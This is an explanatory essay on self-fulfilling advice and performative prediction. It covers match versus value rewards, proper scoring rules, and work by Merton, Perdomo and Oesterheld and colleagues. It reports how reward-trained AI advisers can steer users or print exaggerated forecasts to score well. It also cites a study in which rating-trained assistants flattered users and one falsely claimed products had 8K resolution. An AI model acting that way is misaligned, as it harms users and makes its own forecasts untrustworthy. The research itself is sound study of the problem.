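# Self-fulfilling advice: what happens when an adviser is rewarded for its recommendations coming true

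## What it means to reward advice for coming true

Self-fulfilling advice is a recommendation or forecast that helps cause the outcome that makes it true. It becomes a practical problem when somebody rewards an adviser, human or machine, for being right. For example, a student asks her college's AI study adviser which mathematics course she should choose next term. The adviser recommends introductory statistics and says that she will pass. She enrols, and the adviser earns a reward if the college records a passing grade.

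The recommendation is what the adviser tells the student to do, in this case to take statistics. The forecast is what the adviser says will happen, either as a flat statement or as a probability, say 70%. It is usually conditional, applying only if she takes the course. The realised outcome is what then happens, which covers whether she enrols, what grade she gets, and whatever follows from them. The reward is a number computed afterwards from the realised outcome, often by comparing that outcome with what the adviser said.

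A human adviser's reward might be a bonus or a good reputation. An AI system is rewarded through reinforcement learning, in which the system produces many outputs, each output gets a score, and the training procedure adjusts the system's internal parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The adjustment does not depend on why an output scored well. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, advice that led to passes becomes more common, whether the student passed because the course suited her, because nobody ever fails it, or because the adviser sent her reminders every evening until the exam.

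### Four rewards that look alike

To say that the adviser earns its reward "for being right" can mean at least four things.

- Accuracy: the forecast agreed with the outcome. The adviser said that she would pass, and she passed.
- Success on the stated test: she did what the adviser recommended, and the result met the test that came with the recommendation, in this case a pass.
- Compliance: she did as the adviser told her. She enrolled, and what happened afterwards does not count.
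- Benefit: she ended up better off. She can now read the studies that her job requires, for instance, or she kept her evenings free of a course she did not need.

In an ordinary good term all four go together, which is why people confuse them. They come apart in cases like these.

| What happens | Accuracy | Stated test | Compliance | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She enrols and passes, but knew the material already and gains nothing | pays | pays | pays | does not pay |
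| She enrols and fails, but learns what she needed for work | does not pay | does not pay | pays | pays |
| The adviser recommends a hard course, forecasts a fail at the first attempt, and she fails it and gains nothing | pays | does not pay | pays | does not pay |
| She ignores the advice and takes another course, which gets her a better job | no forecast to score | does not pay | does not pay | pays |

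Accuracy, success on the stated test and compliance are all match rewards, meaning they depend on whether the outcome agrees with the recommendation or forecast, regardless of how good it is for the user. Benefit is a value reward, which depends on how good the outcome is for the user. Let *a* be what the adviser said and *o* the outcome. A simple match reward is 1 if *o* agrees with *a* and 0 otherwise. A value reward is *u*(*o*), where *u* measures how good an outcome is for this student, and *a* does not appear in the formula.

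Success on the stated test is the easiest match reward to mistake for a value reward, because passing is normally good. But the adviser chose the course, which partly determines how valuable a pass is. The adviser receives the same reward of 1 for a pass whether the course challenges the student or repeats last year's material.

A value reward can be high because of good luck that the adviser had no part in, as the last row of the table shows, and it depends on a measurement of *u*, which may be poor. But it is not higher merely because the adviser had announced the outcome.

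### Why designers turn to outcomes

To avoid these problems, a college could ask the student whether the advice was good. Much of the training of chat assistants uses the same idea. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training then pushes the assistant towards answers that the second model scores highly. But the student gives her rating at the end of the conversation, before she has attended any lectures, so she can only rate what she expects to happen, and her expectations come largely from the adviser she is rating.

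Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define a person's foresight value as the value she expects, given her beliefs at the end of the interaction. Since those beliefs depend on what the assistant told her, an assistant can get a higher rating by raising her hopes. To test whether training would lead assistants to do this, the researchers fine-tuned small open language models as advisers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. The assistant had a full table of the features and costs of three options, while the user had to get most of that information by asking. Another language model played the user and gave the ratings. Separately, they scored the outcomes: 0 for choosing nothing, −1 for an option that missed the user's requirement, and, for a suitable option, the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price the user paid, so at most 1.

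When assistants were trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but this measure of real usefulness fell in all three settings, including course advising. One of the shopping assistants claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer had asked for, when neither did.

Those users were simulated, but Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online for the shopping task. People who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings gave it an average of 3.74 out of 5 just after deciding, and 2.65 once they learned whether the product met their requirement. Their average usefulness score was −0.16, which means that on average they would have done better to buy nothing. The regret rate, based on whether buyers kept or returned the item, was 64%. The task was very stylised, with answers written in advance and an "outcome" that arrived moments later as a line of information, so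 the size of the gap is no guide to real study advice. But the mechanism requires only that the rater cannot yet see the consequences, which is true of a student in the first week of term.

The obvious repair is to wait and score what actually happened, though Liang and colleagues took a shortcut by showing raters simulated consequences before asking for the rating. Scoring actual outcomes still requires a standard to score them against. In their formal model, the user's utility is a sum over everything that happens to her across a long period, and it depends on preferences that the AI system does not know beforehand. A college has no record of that sum, but it does have the enrolment list and grades for every student on the same day. A team that sets out to reward good outcomes could therefore end up rewarding matches between advice and outcomes, since that requires only a record of what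 the adviser said and what happened.

### Two ways to get a match

A match reward depends only on whether the outcome agrees with the advice, so an adviser earns the same reward whether it works out what will happen and says so, or says something and then gets it to happen. The second route is called steering, which means changing the user's actions, beliefs or circumstances because the change makes the advice come true.

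An example from the British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) fits this best. A man goes round a town buying things from a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. The two pieces of paper may end up identical, and the difference between them shows only when one doesn't match the purchases. Suppose the man buys margarine. If his shopping list has butter on it, Anscombe says in a passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance", and it would be absurd to correct it by crossing out "butter". If the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in the detective's record.

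Later philosophers named this difference "direction of fit". The phrase is not Anscombe's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates the habit of crediting her with the idea to John Searle's work in 1975. It reads her as distinguishing two ways of knowing what happens, by observing it and by intentionally doing it. The later usage is more useful for advice. *Against representations with two directions of fit* explains it in terms of what should change when what is written down doesn't match the world. If an item is written down but isn't in the basket, the shopper should add it to the basket, while the detective should correct his record.

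If we pay the detective for every line of his record that matches the basket, he can earn the money by watching more closely. He can also write down "butter" in advance and drop a packet into the basket when the shopper looks away. That record will match as well as an honest one, so anybody who checks only the record against the basket will pay him in full.

Advice can contain both recommendations and predictions. "Take statistics" is a recommendation, and it serves its purpose if the student accepts it and enrols. "You will pass" is a prediction, and insofar as it is one, the adviser should revise it if it looks likely to be wrong. The student may well want help passing, and an adviser that gives it may be doing its job. But the reason to help is that she wants to pass, not that the adviser predicted she would.

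Some philosophers think "direction of fit" is a bad idea. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, argues that the two directions are not symmetrical. Beliefs ought to fit the world without much qualification, but there is no similar requirement that the world fit a desire, such as somebody's desire to commit murder out of curiosity. Frost reads Anscombe as separating mistakes in judgment from mistakes in performance, which have different standards.

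That seems right, and it doesn't undermine the point about rewards. The match between the basket and a list or record is symmetric, but the standards people apply to lists and records are not, as Frost says. The shopper may change the basket because he or his wife wanted butter, whereas nobody has a reason to buy butter because a detective wrote it down. A match reward leaves out this difference.

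### Scoring a probability

A prediction such as "you will pass" is either right or wrong, but a forecast of 70% needs a finer measure. The choice of measure matters even when the advice does not affect the outcome.

One simple scheme rewards the adviser with the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it said she had a 70% chance of passing, it gets 0.7 if she passes and 0.3 if she fails. This scheme rewards exaggeration. If the adviser believes her chance is 70%, saying so brings an expected reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while saying 100% brings 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70.

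A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to misreport. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats a score as a reward that the forecaster wants to maximize. S(P, Q) is the expected score of a forecaster who reports the probabilities P when her real judgment is Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) is at least as large as S(P, Q) for every P, so that no other report does better on average than the honest one. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse.

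The best-known example is the quadratic score. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, define it as twice the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred, minus the sum of the squares of all the forecast's probabilities. For a forecast of 70% pass and 30% fail, the sum of squares is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. If she passes, the score is 1.4 − 0.58 = 0.82, and if she fails, it is 0.6 − 0.58 = 0.02. For an adviser who believes her chance of passing is 70%, the possible reports compare as follows.

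| Reported chance of a pass | Score if she passes | Score if she fails | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

An honest report always has the highest expected score. If *q* is the real chance of a pass and *p* is the reported chance, the expected quadratic score is *q*² + (1 − *q*)² − 2(*p* − *q*)². The report affects only the last term, a penalty that grows with the distance between *p* and *q* and is zero when they are equal.

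The quadratic score is a rescaled Brier score. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, so lower is better. The quadratic score is 1 minus twice the Brier score, so the two rank forecasts identically.

In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers thought of a score as a reward system for human experts, according to *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008). They argued for proper scores on the grounds that an expert's stated probability should not depend on how she is paid. Forecasting tournaments still use such scores. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that Good Judgment Open evaluates its forecasters with the Brier score and Metaculus with the logarithmic score, both of which are strictly proper. The logarithmic score is the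 logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that, with its sign reversed, it is also the loss that developers minimise when they train large language models to predict text.

The algebra above guarantees honesty only when *q* stays fixed as *p* varies, that is, when the adviser's prediction does not affect the student's chance of passing. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that earlier work on proper scoring rules assumes that predictions do not influence the events they predict. But a student who hears "95%" in September may stop studying, and one who hears "40%" may find a tutor, so *q* can change with *p*.

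## Forecasts that change what they forecast

When a student's chance of passing can depend on the forecast she hears, the forecast can be accurate or have influence without doing both. Let *q*₀ be her chance of passing if the adviser says nothing, and *q*(*p*) her chance after the adviser announces a probability *p*. The forecast is accurate if *p* equals *q*(*p*), and it has influence if *q*(*p*) differs from *q*₀. For example, a forecast of 80% is accurate if her chance after hearing it is 80%, and it has influence if her chance would have been different had the adviser said nothing.

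| Her chance if she hears nothing | Her chance after hearing "80%" | What the forecast did |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | Accurate, with no influence |
| 60% | 80% | Accurate because of its influence, so self-fulfilling |
| 60% | 70% | Raised her chance, but is still too optimistic |
| 80% | 60% | Self-defeating, for example because she studies less |

A performative prediction is one that changes the probability of what it predicts. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I apologize", performs an action instead of describing one. A forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow comes true every time, but it isn't performative, because the sun would have risen anyway. So any definition of "self-fulfilling" has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the forecast.

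### From Merton's bank to a definition

The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the sociologist Robert K. Merton. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) describes a fictional bank that is sound in 1932 until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue frightens other depositors, and the bank fails. Merton says it would have survived for many years without the rumour. He contrasts this with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not depend on what astronomers predict. He also describes a student so convinced he will fail that he worries instead of studying, and then does badly.

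Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads to behaviour that makes the belief true. The prophet can then cite the outcome as proof that he was right from the start. In a footnote, Merton mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour in a way that makes the prediction fail. Later writers usually call this a self-defeating prophecy.

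The requirement that the belief start out false is hard to apply. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives the example of police who attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. It is hard to say whether the crowd was "really" violent before the police arrived. Biggs drops the requirement and asks whether the crowd would have dispersed if the police had shown restraint. He allows the belief to be false or merely arbitrary, meaning a different belief would have created a different reality. This definition suits study advice, because there may be no settled fact about whether a student will pass a course she hasn't started.

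Biggs's second criterion is that at least some of the people involved must mistakenly think the belief simply reflected the facts. This excludes conventions like driving on the left in Britain, where drivers know they do it because they expect others to. The criterion makes sense for explaining prejudice or bank runs, but it matters less for rewards, because an adviser with a match reward earns the same whether or not the student understands why she passed.

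King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, offer a more detailed definition. Somebody treats the prediction as credible and uses it, the use affects a system that is sensitive to it, and the predicted outcome happens because of that effect. They distinguish three cases, which look like this for a student whose adviser forecasts a pass:

- In a transformative case, the forecast leads her teacher to set harder exercises, she learns from them and passes, and she would otherwise have failed.
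- In an operative case, the exercises are again why she passes, but without them she would have found some other motivation and passed anyway.
- In a self-securing case, the forecast makes her teacher ready to mark generously, but her work is so good that the generosity never comes into play.

King and Mertens count transformative and operative cases as self-fulfilling, but not self-securing ones, where the forecast guarantees the outcome without producing it. They compare the operative case to a careless bonfire that causes a forest fire, even though lightning would have started one shortly afterwards.

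The operative case is a problem for simple counterfactual tests, including Biggs's, because she would pass without the forecast too, though in a different way. A forecast is therefore best called self-fulfilling when it comes true and the response to it is one of the causes. Comparing the outcome with and without the forecast is the main evidence for this, but it can miss cases where another cause would have produced the same outcome.

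### What can be wrong with a true prediction

Critics of self-fulfilling predictions usually object to the outcome, as when a lender's pessimism drives a borrower into default. King and Mertens ask what else might be wrong, and one fault they identify is the "process mistake", which is to treat something as independent of what you are doing when you are influencing it. A lender who thinks of credit risk as a fixed property of the borrower makes this mistake if his own interest rate raises the risk. The mistake also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible, because the forecaster can say she was only predicting and the lender can say he was only relying on the forecast.

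They also argue that self-fulfilling predictions hide errors, and illustrate this with a thought experiment about police captains who receive daily forecasts of where crime will be high. Because of a software bug, the forecasts are essentially random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted areas, where they record more crime than they otherwise would have, so the forecasts look accurate. Another changes which officers patrol those areas but not how many. Her forecasts turn out to be wrong, and she starts looking for the fault. A third sends officers away from the predicted areas, so the police record less crime there, and she too notices that something is wrong.

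Only the first captain sees forecasts that seem to work, and she will probably trust them more next month. If the data scientists also use her crime figures to update their model, the error gets into the next set of forecasts. Similarly, an automated training procedure that rewards forecasts for matching outcomes would reinforce random forecasts if people's reactions made them come true.

A forecast can also come true by changing the measurement. The first captain's area may have the same number of offences as before, with police recording more of them. King and Mertens describe a similar effect in school, where a teacher who expects a student to do well marks her essays more kindly. They contrast this with a multiple-choice test, which leaves little room for kind marking, although the teacher's expectations could still affect how much the student learns.

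The story of the captains is invented, so it can't show how often this happens. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, complain that researchers on algorithmic fairness have paid much attention to bias and discrimination and very little to the ethics of predictions that shape the world. They think such predictions place new responsibilities on developers, the organisations that deploy the systems, and regulators.

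### Whether a public forecast can be right at all

Economists worried instead that a forecaster might never be able to get it right. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public prediction can defeat itself. A forecaster who expects people to react can adjust the forecast, but then people react to the adjusted forecast. In a 1954 paper on elections, Herbert Simon described the pollster's version of this problem as a possible "vicious circle"; *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* quotes the paper at length.

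Simon, along with Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani in another 1954 paper, showed that a forecast can still be accurate after people have heard it and acted on it. Suppose a student studies less the more confident the adviser sounds, so that her chance after hearing a forecast *p* is *q*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.5*p*. If the adviser announces 90%, her chance drops to 45%. If the adviser then corrects the forecast to 45%, her chance rises to 67.5%. But if the adviser announces 60%, her chance is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, as forecast. Such a forecast is called self-consistent, and mathematicians call its value a fixed point.

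On a graph of the student's resulting probability against the probability the adviser announces, a self-consistent forecast is a point where the curve meets the diagonal, because the two probabilities are equal there. If the adviser announces 0%, the student's real chance can't be lower, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. If the adviser announces 100%, the student's chance can't be higher, so the curve ends on or below it. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, so at least one self-consistent forecast exists.

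*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) explains how Grunberg and Modigliani applied the same idea to a market where sellers' expectations, and therefore the price, depend on the published price forecast. They only needed the price to respond continuously to the forecast and stay within bounds.

As Palacio-Vera points out, a correct public forecast may exist without any forecaster ever finding it. The forecaster has to know how people will respond, including how far they will believe the forecast, and a different degree of belief gives a different fixed point. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained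 that in most cases where public predictions defeat themselves, at least one correct prediction exists in principle.

More than one forecast of the same election can come true if published. Suppose a candidate would get 48% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. A forecast of 47% might lead to 47%, while a forecast of 55% might attract enough people who like backing a winner to produce 55%. Both forecasts would be right, but the second would change who wins. Simon proved that at least one confirmed forecast leaves the winner unchanged, and noted that there may be others that change the winner.

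Palacio-Vera's model shows when this is most likely. It has two types of people, "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a busy road are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If everybody is a tracker and believes the forecaster completely, a correct public forecast is possible even where a correct private one is not, because people make whatever the forecaster announces come true. Merton's bank fits this, since a trusted forecast of either collapse or survival could have come true.

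### Stable and optimal predictors

Machine-learning researchers later developed a general formalism for the problem. In supervised learning, a model learns from past cases to predict an outcome from a set of features, and the usual theory assumes that new cases come from the same distribution whichever model the designer chooses. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption. In its notation, θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying the model. For instance, if a bank uses its model to charge risky borrowers more, the higher charges may cause more of them to default.

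This gives two ideas of a good predictor where there used to be one.

- A performatively stable predictor has the lowest error on the data that it produces itself. Once the designers have deployed it, retraining on the new data would give them the same model back.
- A performatively optimal predictor has the lowest error when each candidate is tested on the data that it would itself produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, but the example works equally well with two types of student. Suppose that, without any influence from forecasts, strong students pass 70% of the time and weak students 30%. Suppose also that for every 10 points a forecast is above or below 50%, the student's chance of passing moves 2 points in the same direction. Their formulas then give these figures for a strong student.

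| Forecast | Her actual chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, correct if forecasts had no effect | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75%, the stable forecast | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83%, the optimal forecast | 77% | 0.183 |

Ordinary retraining finds the stable forecast. The designers announce 70% and observe that 74% pass, so they announce 74% and observe 74.8%, and after a few rounds they settle at 75%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when the error measure is well behaved and the population's response to a change in the model is weak enough. If the response is too strong or too abrupt, retraining may never settle. For example, if a student hires a tutor and passes whenever the forecast is below 50%, but stops working and fails whenever it is 50% or more, the designers will alternate between forecasting 100% and 0% forever.

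The optimal forecast in the table is inaccurate. It is 83% when the real chance is 77%, and its average error is lower only because the exaggeration makes the outcome more predictable. For weak students, the optimal forecast is too low by the same amount. It gives them a 17% chance, and their actual chance falls from 30% to 23%.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, describe two ways to do well at performative prediction. Any firm can learn to predict the existing population better, but a firm whose predictions strongly affect people may also gain by steering them. A match reward gives an adviser the same choice.

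In the general formalism, a model can change any of the data, including the features. For instance, people may rearrange their finances to get a better score from a bank's model. Advice to one person usually fits a narrower case, in which only her own outcome changes in response to the prediction about her. The student's earlier grades stay the same whatever the adviser says. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues (2022) study this case in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, and Kim and Perdomo (2022) call it outcome performativity in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) defines it for yes-or-no outcomes by letting the probability of a "yes" depend on both the person's features and the prediction she receives. This probability is the *q*(*p*) used above, with the features added.

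Perdomo gives a modern answer to Morgenstern for this narrower case. He shows that a learning algorithm can always efficiently find forecasts that match the outcomes they influence, even if people respond in sudden jumps, provided the outcomes lie within a bounded range and the forecaster can randomise. For the student who hires a tutor if the forecast is below 50%, an adviser could toss a coin and announce either 49% or 51%. She passes after hearing 49% and fails after hearing 51%, so over many such students the average forecast and the pass rate are both 50%. Any test too coarse to distinguish 49% from 51% would detect no error.

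A forecaster is calibrated if, among the people she gives a 70% chance, 70% succeed. Perdomo also shows that forecasts can pass very strict versions of this test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes, while having the largest error of any available predictor. Suppose that if a college forecasts 50% for everybody, teachers leave the students alone and half of them pass, but if it forecasts 100%, teachers give everybody extra help and they all pass. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the 50% forecast gives no information about which students will pass. A forecast of 0% would also be calibrated if it led the college to cancel the exam.

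The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) classifies methods by how much the designer knows about how people respond to predictions. Checking that a predictor is stable means testing only that predictor against the data it produces, while checking that it is optimal means comparing it with every alternative, each on the data that alternative would have produced. Optimal predictors are therefore much harder to find and verify. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works and finds that practitioners had no straightforward way to judge how serious the effect is in a given case. It proposes a grid comparing the strength of a model's influence with its impact.

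### Three hard cases

Suppose an adviser forecasts that a student will fail, and nobody believes it. King and Mertens say that a prediction has to seem credible to someone before anyone can use it, so a forecast that everybody ignores can't fulfil itself. But people can react to a forecast they don't believe. The student might be so insulted that she stops attending, and then fail. This probably isn't a self-fulfilling prophecy on King and Mertens' definition, since nobody relied on the prediction, but it is on the causal definition, because her reaction to the forecast caused the failure. The causal definition is more useful for thinking about rewards, because the adviser would be rewarded for the match whether or not anyone relied on the forecast.

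A forecast can also affect a person who never hears it. In an experiment published in 1968, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers at an elementary school that a test had identified children who were about to make remarkable intellectual progress. In fact they had picked about 20% of the children at random. Eight months later those children showed greater gains in IQ than the others. The proposed explanation was that the teachers had treated them differently. Biggs warns that teachers in later replications may have become suspicious, after the press had widely reported the original findings. The design still shows how a forecast can work through a third party, so an adviser may influence a student's result even if it sends its forecast only to her tutor or to an office that allocates places on courses.

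The remaining case is a false forecast that comes true for other reasons. An adviser confuses two students' records and forecasts that the stronger one will fail. The student ignores the forecast, studies as planned, catches flu on exam day and fails. This doesn't meet Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy, which requires that the belief cause the behaviour that makes it true. The forecast came true by luck, but the adviser would still earn a match reward.

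### Advice is supposed to have an effect

A forecast can be useful without changing what it predicts, as most weather forecasts are, but a recommendation that could never change what anybody does would be pointless. A student who asks which course to take wants the answer to affect her choice. If the adviser warns her that she will struggle without more practice, she may also want the warning to make her practice more. So influencing the user can't in itself be the problem with self-fulfilling advice.

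Forecasters sometimes want their predictions to change the outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that the districts can help them. Fybish and Susnjak report that Donal Khosrowi has described two opposing attitudes to this influence, called performativity: seeing it as potentially good and trying to correct for it. He finds neither satisfactory, because welcoming the influence may let the designers' values undermine the model's credibility, while always counteracting it may lose benefits.

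King and Mertens explain the difference by what the people involved know. They say that if everybody understands a "prediction" is only a means of bringing about an outcome, it has become a step towards that outcome rather than a prediction. If a tutor tells a student "you're going to pass this", and both know it means "I'll help you until you do", the tutor isn't deceiving her or making a faulty forecast. The statement is closer to a shared plan.

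The objective the adviser is trained on also matters. Perdomo notes that a designer can choose an error measure that rewards forecasts for matching outcomes, or one that rewards pushing outcomes in a particular direction, such as towards more students graduating. Either measure can produce forecasts that strongly influence outcomes. But under the matching measure, correctly forecasting a weak student's failure scores as well as correctly forecasting a strong student's success. In the example with two types of student, the optimal forecast under this measure lowers the weak student's chance of passing by about seven percentage points, and the only gain is a better score for the forecaster.

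## Why scoring accuracy pays for influence

An adviser that cannot influence the real chance *q* can change only the last term of its expected quadratic score, *q*² + (1 − *q*)² − 2(*p* − *q*)², which is the penalty for inaccuracy. The first two terms measure how predictable the outcome is. Their sum is 1 when *q* is 0% or 100%, and only 0.5 when *q* is 50%. If *q* depends on *p*, the adviser can also raise its score by making the outcome more predictable, and it does best to accept some inaccuracy whenever the gain from predictability exceeds the penalty.

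Oesterheld and colleagues study an adviser that can influence an event only by announcing a probability for it. The announcement changes the event's real chance, and a strictly proper scoring rule then scores the announcement.

### A newspaper that forecasts a bank run

In their example, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. After the newspaper prints a probability *p*, the real chance of a run is

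*q*(*p*) = *p* − 3(*p* − 1/10)(*p* − 3/5)(*p* − 9/10)/2.

The curve is invented, chosen to meet the diagonal three times. The last term is zero when *p* is 10%, 60% or 90%, so each of those forecasts is self-consistent. If the newspaper prints a forecast between 10% and 60%, the real chance is lower than the forecast, and between 60% and 90% it is higher. As in Merton's bank example, the prediction affects the outcome.

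Putting the curve into the quadratic score gives these figures.

| Printed chance of a run | Real chance | Predictability, *q*² + (1 − *q*)² | Penalty for inaccuracy | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.851 | 0.013 | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.849 | 0.005 | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 | 0 | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.898 | 0.006 | 0.892 |

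Among the honest forecasts, the 60% forecast is as accurate as the other two but scores much lower because the outcome is close to 50/50. The 10% and 90% forecasts earn the same score, so a newspaper that cared only about its score would have no reason to choose the one after which the bank would probably survive.

The newspaper scores highest by dishonestly printing that a run is certain. If the real chance stayed at 90% whatever the newspaper printed, that headline would score 0.80, less than the 0.82 for an honest forecast. But the headline frightens more depositors and raises the chance to 94.6%. The newspaper loses 0.006 for inaccuracy and gains 0.078 because the outcome is more predictable.

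With this curve, the forecast that scores best ruins the bank. Printing 0% still leaves an 8.1% chance of a run, while printing 100% leaves only a 5.4% chance that the bank survives, so the alarming headline produces the more predictable result. With a different curve, the reassuring headline could score better. The score depends on which outcome is easier to make nearly certain, but depositors care whether the bank survives. Over a hundred such banks, printing 100% would bring down about 95, while printing 10% would bring down ten. The newspaper that printed 100% would still have been right almost every time.

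The quadratic and logarithmic scores share this problem. With the logarithmic score, the best forecast for the same bank is about 97%, while the real chance is about 94%.

### Honest forecasts almost never score highest

For a yes-or-no event under the quadratic score, a little calculus gives a condition that the best forecast must meet, unless it is 0% or 100%:

*p* − *q*(*p*) = *q*′(*p*) × (*p* − ½).

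Here *q*′(*p*) is the slope of the response, or how many points the real chance moves for each point the forecast moves. The left side is the forecast's error. It is zero only if the slope is zero at that point, so that a small change in the forecast has no effect, or if the forecast is exactly 50%.

If people move towards the forecast, the slope is positive and the highest-scoring forecast is more extreme than the honest one. If they move away from it, the slope is negative and the highest-scoring forecast is closer to 50%. The student who studies less the more confident her adviser sounds has a chance of 0.9 − 0.5*p*, so the only honest forecast for her is 60%, which scores 0.52. If the adviser announces 57.5% instead, her real chance is 61.25% and the forecast scores 0.5225. The gain is tiny, but a training procedure that follows the score would still end up at 57.5%.

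Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version. They show that if the response is drawn at random from a wide family of smooth curves, then for any sufficiently smooth strictly proper scoring rule, the probability that an honest forecast scores highest is zero. The theorem covers only forecasts that give every outcome some chance, so it excludes the case where printing 100% makes a run certain. That forecast would be honest and would earn the maximum score of 1, even though it caused the run.

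The problem also remains when only one forecast is self-consistent. Suppose a suggestible student's chance of passing is 0.06 + 0.9*p* when the adviser forecasts *p*. Only a forecast of 60% is self-consistent, and it earns 0.52. Telling her she is certain to pass makes her chance 96% and earns 0.92. The proof in the paper works the same way. If people did whatever the adviser announced, every forecast would be honest and more extreme ones would score higher. If they come close to doing so, but only one forecast is honest, an extreme forecast still scores higher.

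### How far the best forecast can stray

Oesterheld and colleagues show that the error has an upper limit, which depends on the strength of the influence and the shape of the scoring rule. Every proper scoring rule has a curve that gives an honest forecaster's expected score at each level of belief. For the quadratic score, this is the predictability term in the table above. The adviser gains a lot by making the outcome more predictable where the curve is steep, and loses a lot by misreporting where it bends sharply. The error is at most the strength of the influence multiplied by the steepness and divided by the bend.

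For a yes-or-no event under the quadratic score, this limit is the steepest slope of the response multiplied by the distance between the forecast and 50%. If a student's chance moves 2 points for every 10 points of forecast, the error cannot exceed 10 points. For the same student, the limit under the logarithmic score is about 4.5 points. The logarithmic score is also safer, because its penalty is unlimited when a forecaster calls something impossible and it happens. Under the quadratic score, the highest-scoring forecast is often exactly 0% or 100%, even when the true chance is not.

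Designers could therefore look for a score whose steepness is always small compared with its bend. With two outcomes, a rule whose stakes grow exponentially along the scale has this property and can push the error as close to zero as they like. But it penalizes misreports very unevenly. Suppose designers want errors of at most one percentage point even if a student's chance can move a full point for each point of forecast. The rule then penalizes a misreport near 67% about 4,000 times as heavily as the same misreport near 50%. An AI system trained on such a rule might learn very little about the cases near 50%, and nobody would pay a human forecaster on that basis. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such tight limits on error has similarly uneven penalties.

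The exponential rule also doesn't remove the choice between honest forecasts. In the bank example, the best forecast would be close to either 10% or 90%, depending on which outcome the designers treated as the first. Designers who know that a run is bad could arrange the rule to favour the safe bank, but they would then be rewarding an outcome they want as well as accuracy.

With three or more outcomes, even this repair fails. Suppose a student may pass, fail or withdraw. An adviser can misstate the balance between failing and withdrawing in a way that raises the student's chance of passing. The proof relies on this kind of effect, in which misreporting the chances of some outcomes changes the chance of another. No proper scoring rule can rule out such misreports, and when influence is weak, the unavoidable error shrinks only in proportion to the influence.

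Oesterheld and colleagues estimated how large the errors might be by simulating forecasts over five outcomes with the quadratic score. They generated 1,000 random linear responses, dropped 52 because the calculation took longer than two minutes, and found the highest-scoring forecast for the other 948. They measured the error as the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the five probabilities. The average error was about 0.10, equivalent to overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. A quarter of the errors were above 0.138 and a quarter were below 0.042. In the yes-or-no case, the worst errors reached the theoretical limit whenever the slope was 0.5 or less. They fell at steeper slopes, because almost any forecast is nearly right when the real chance closely follows it.

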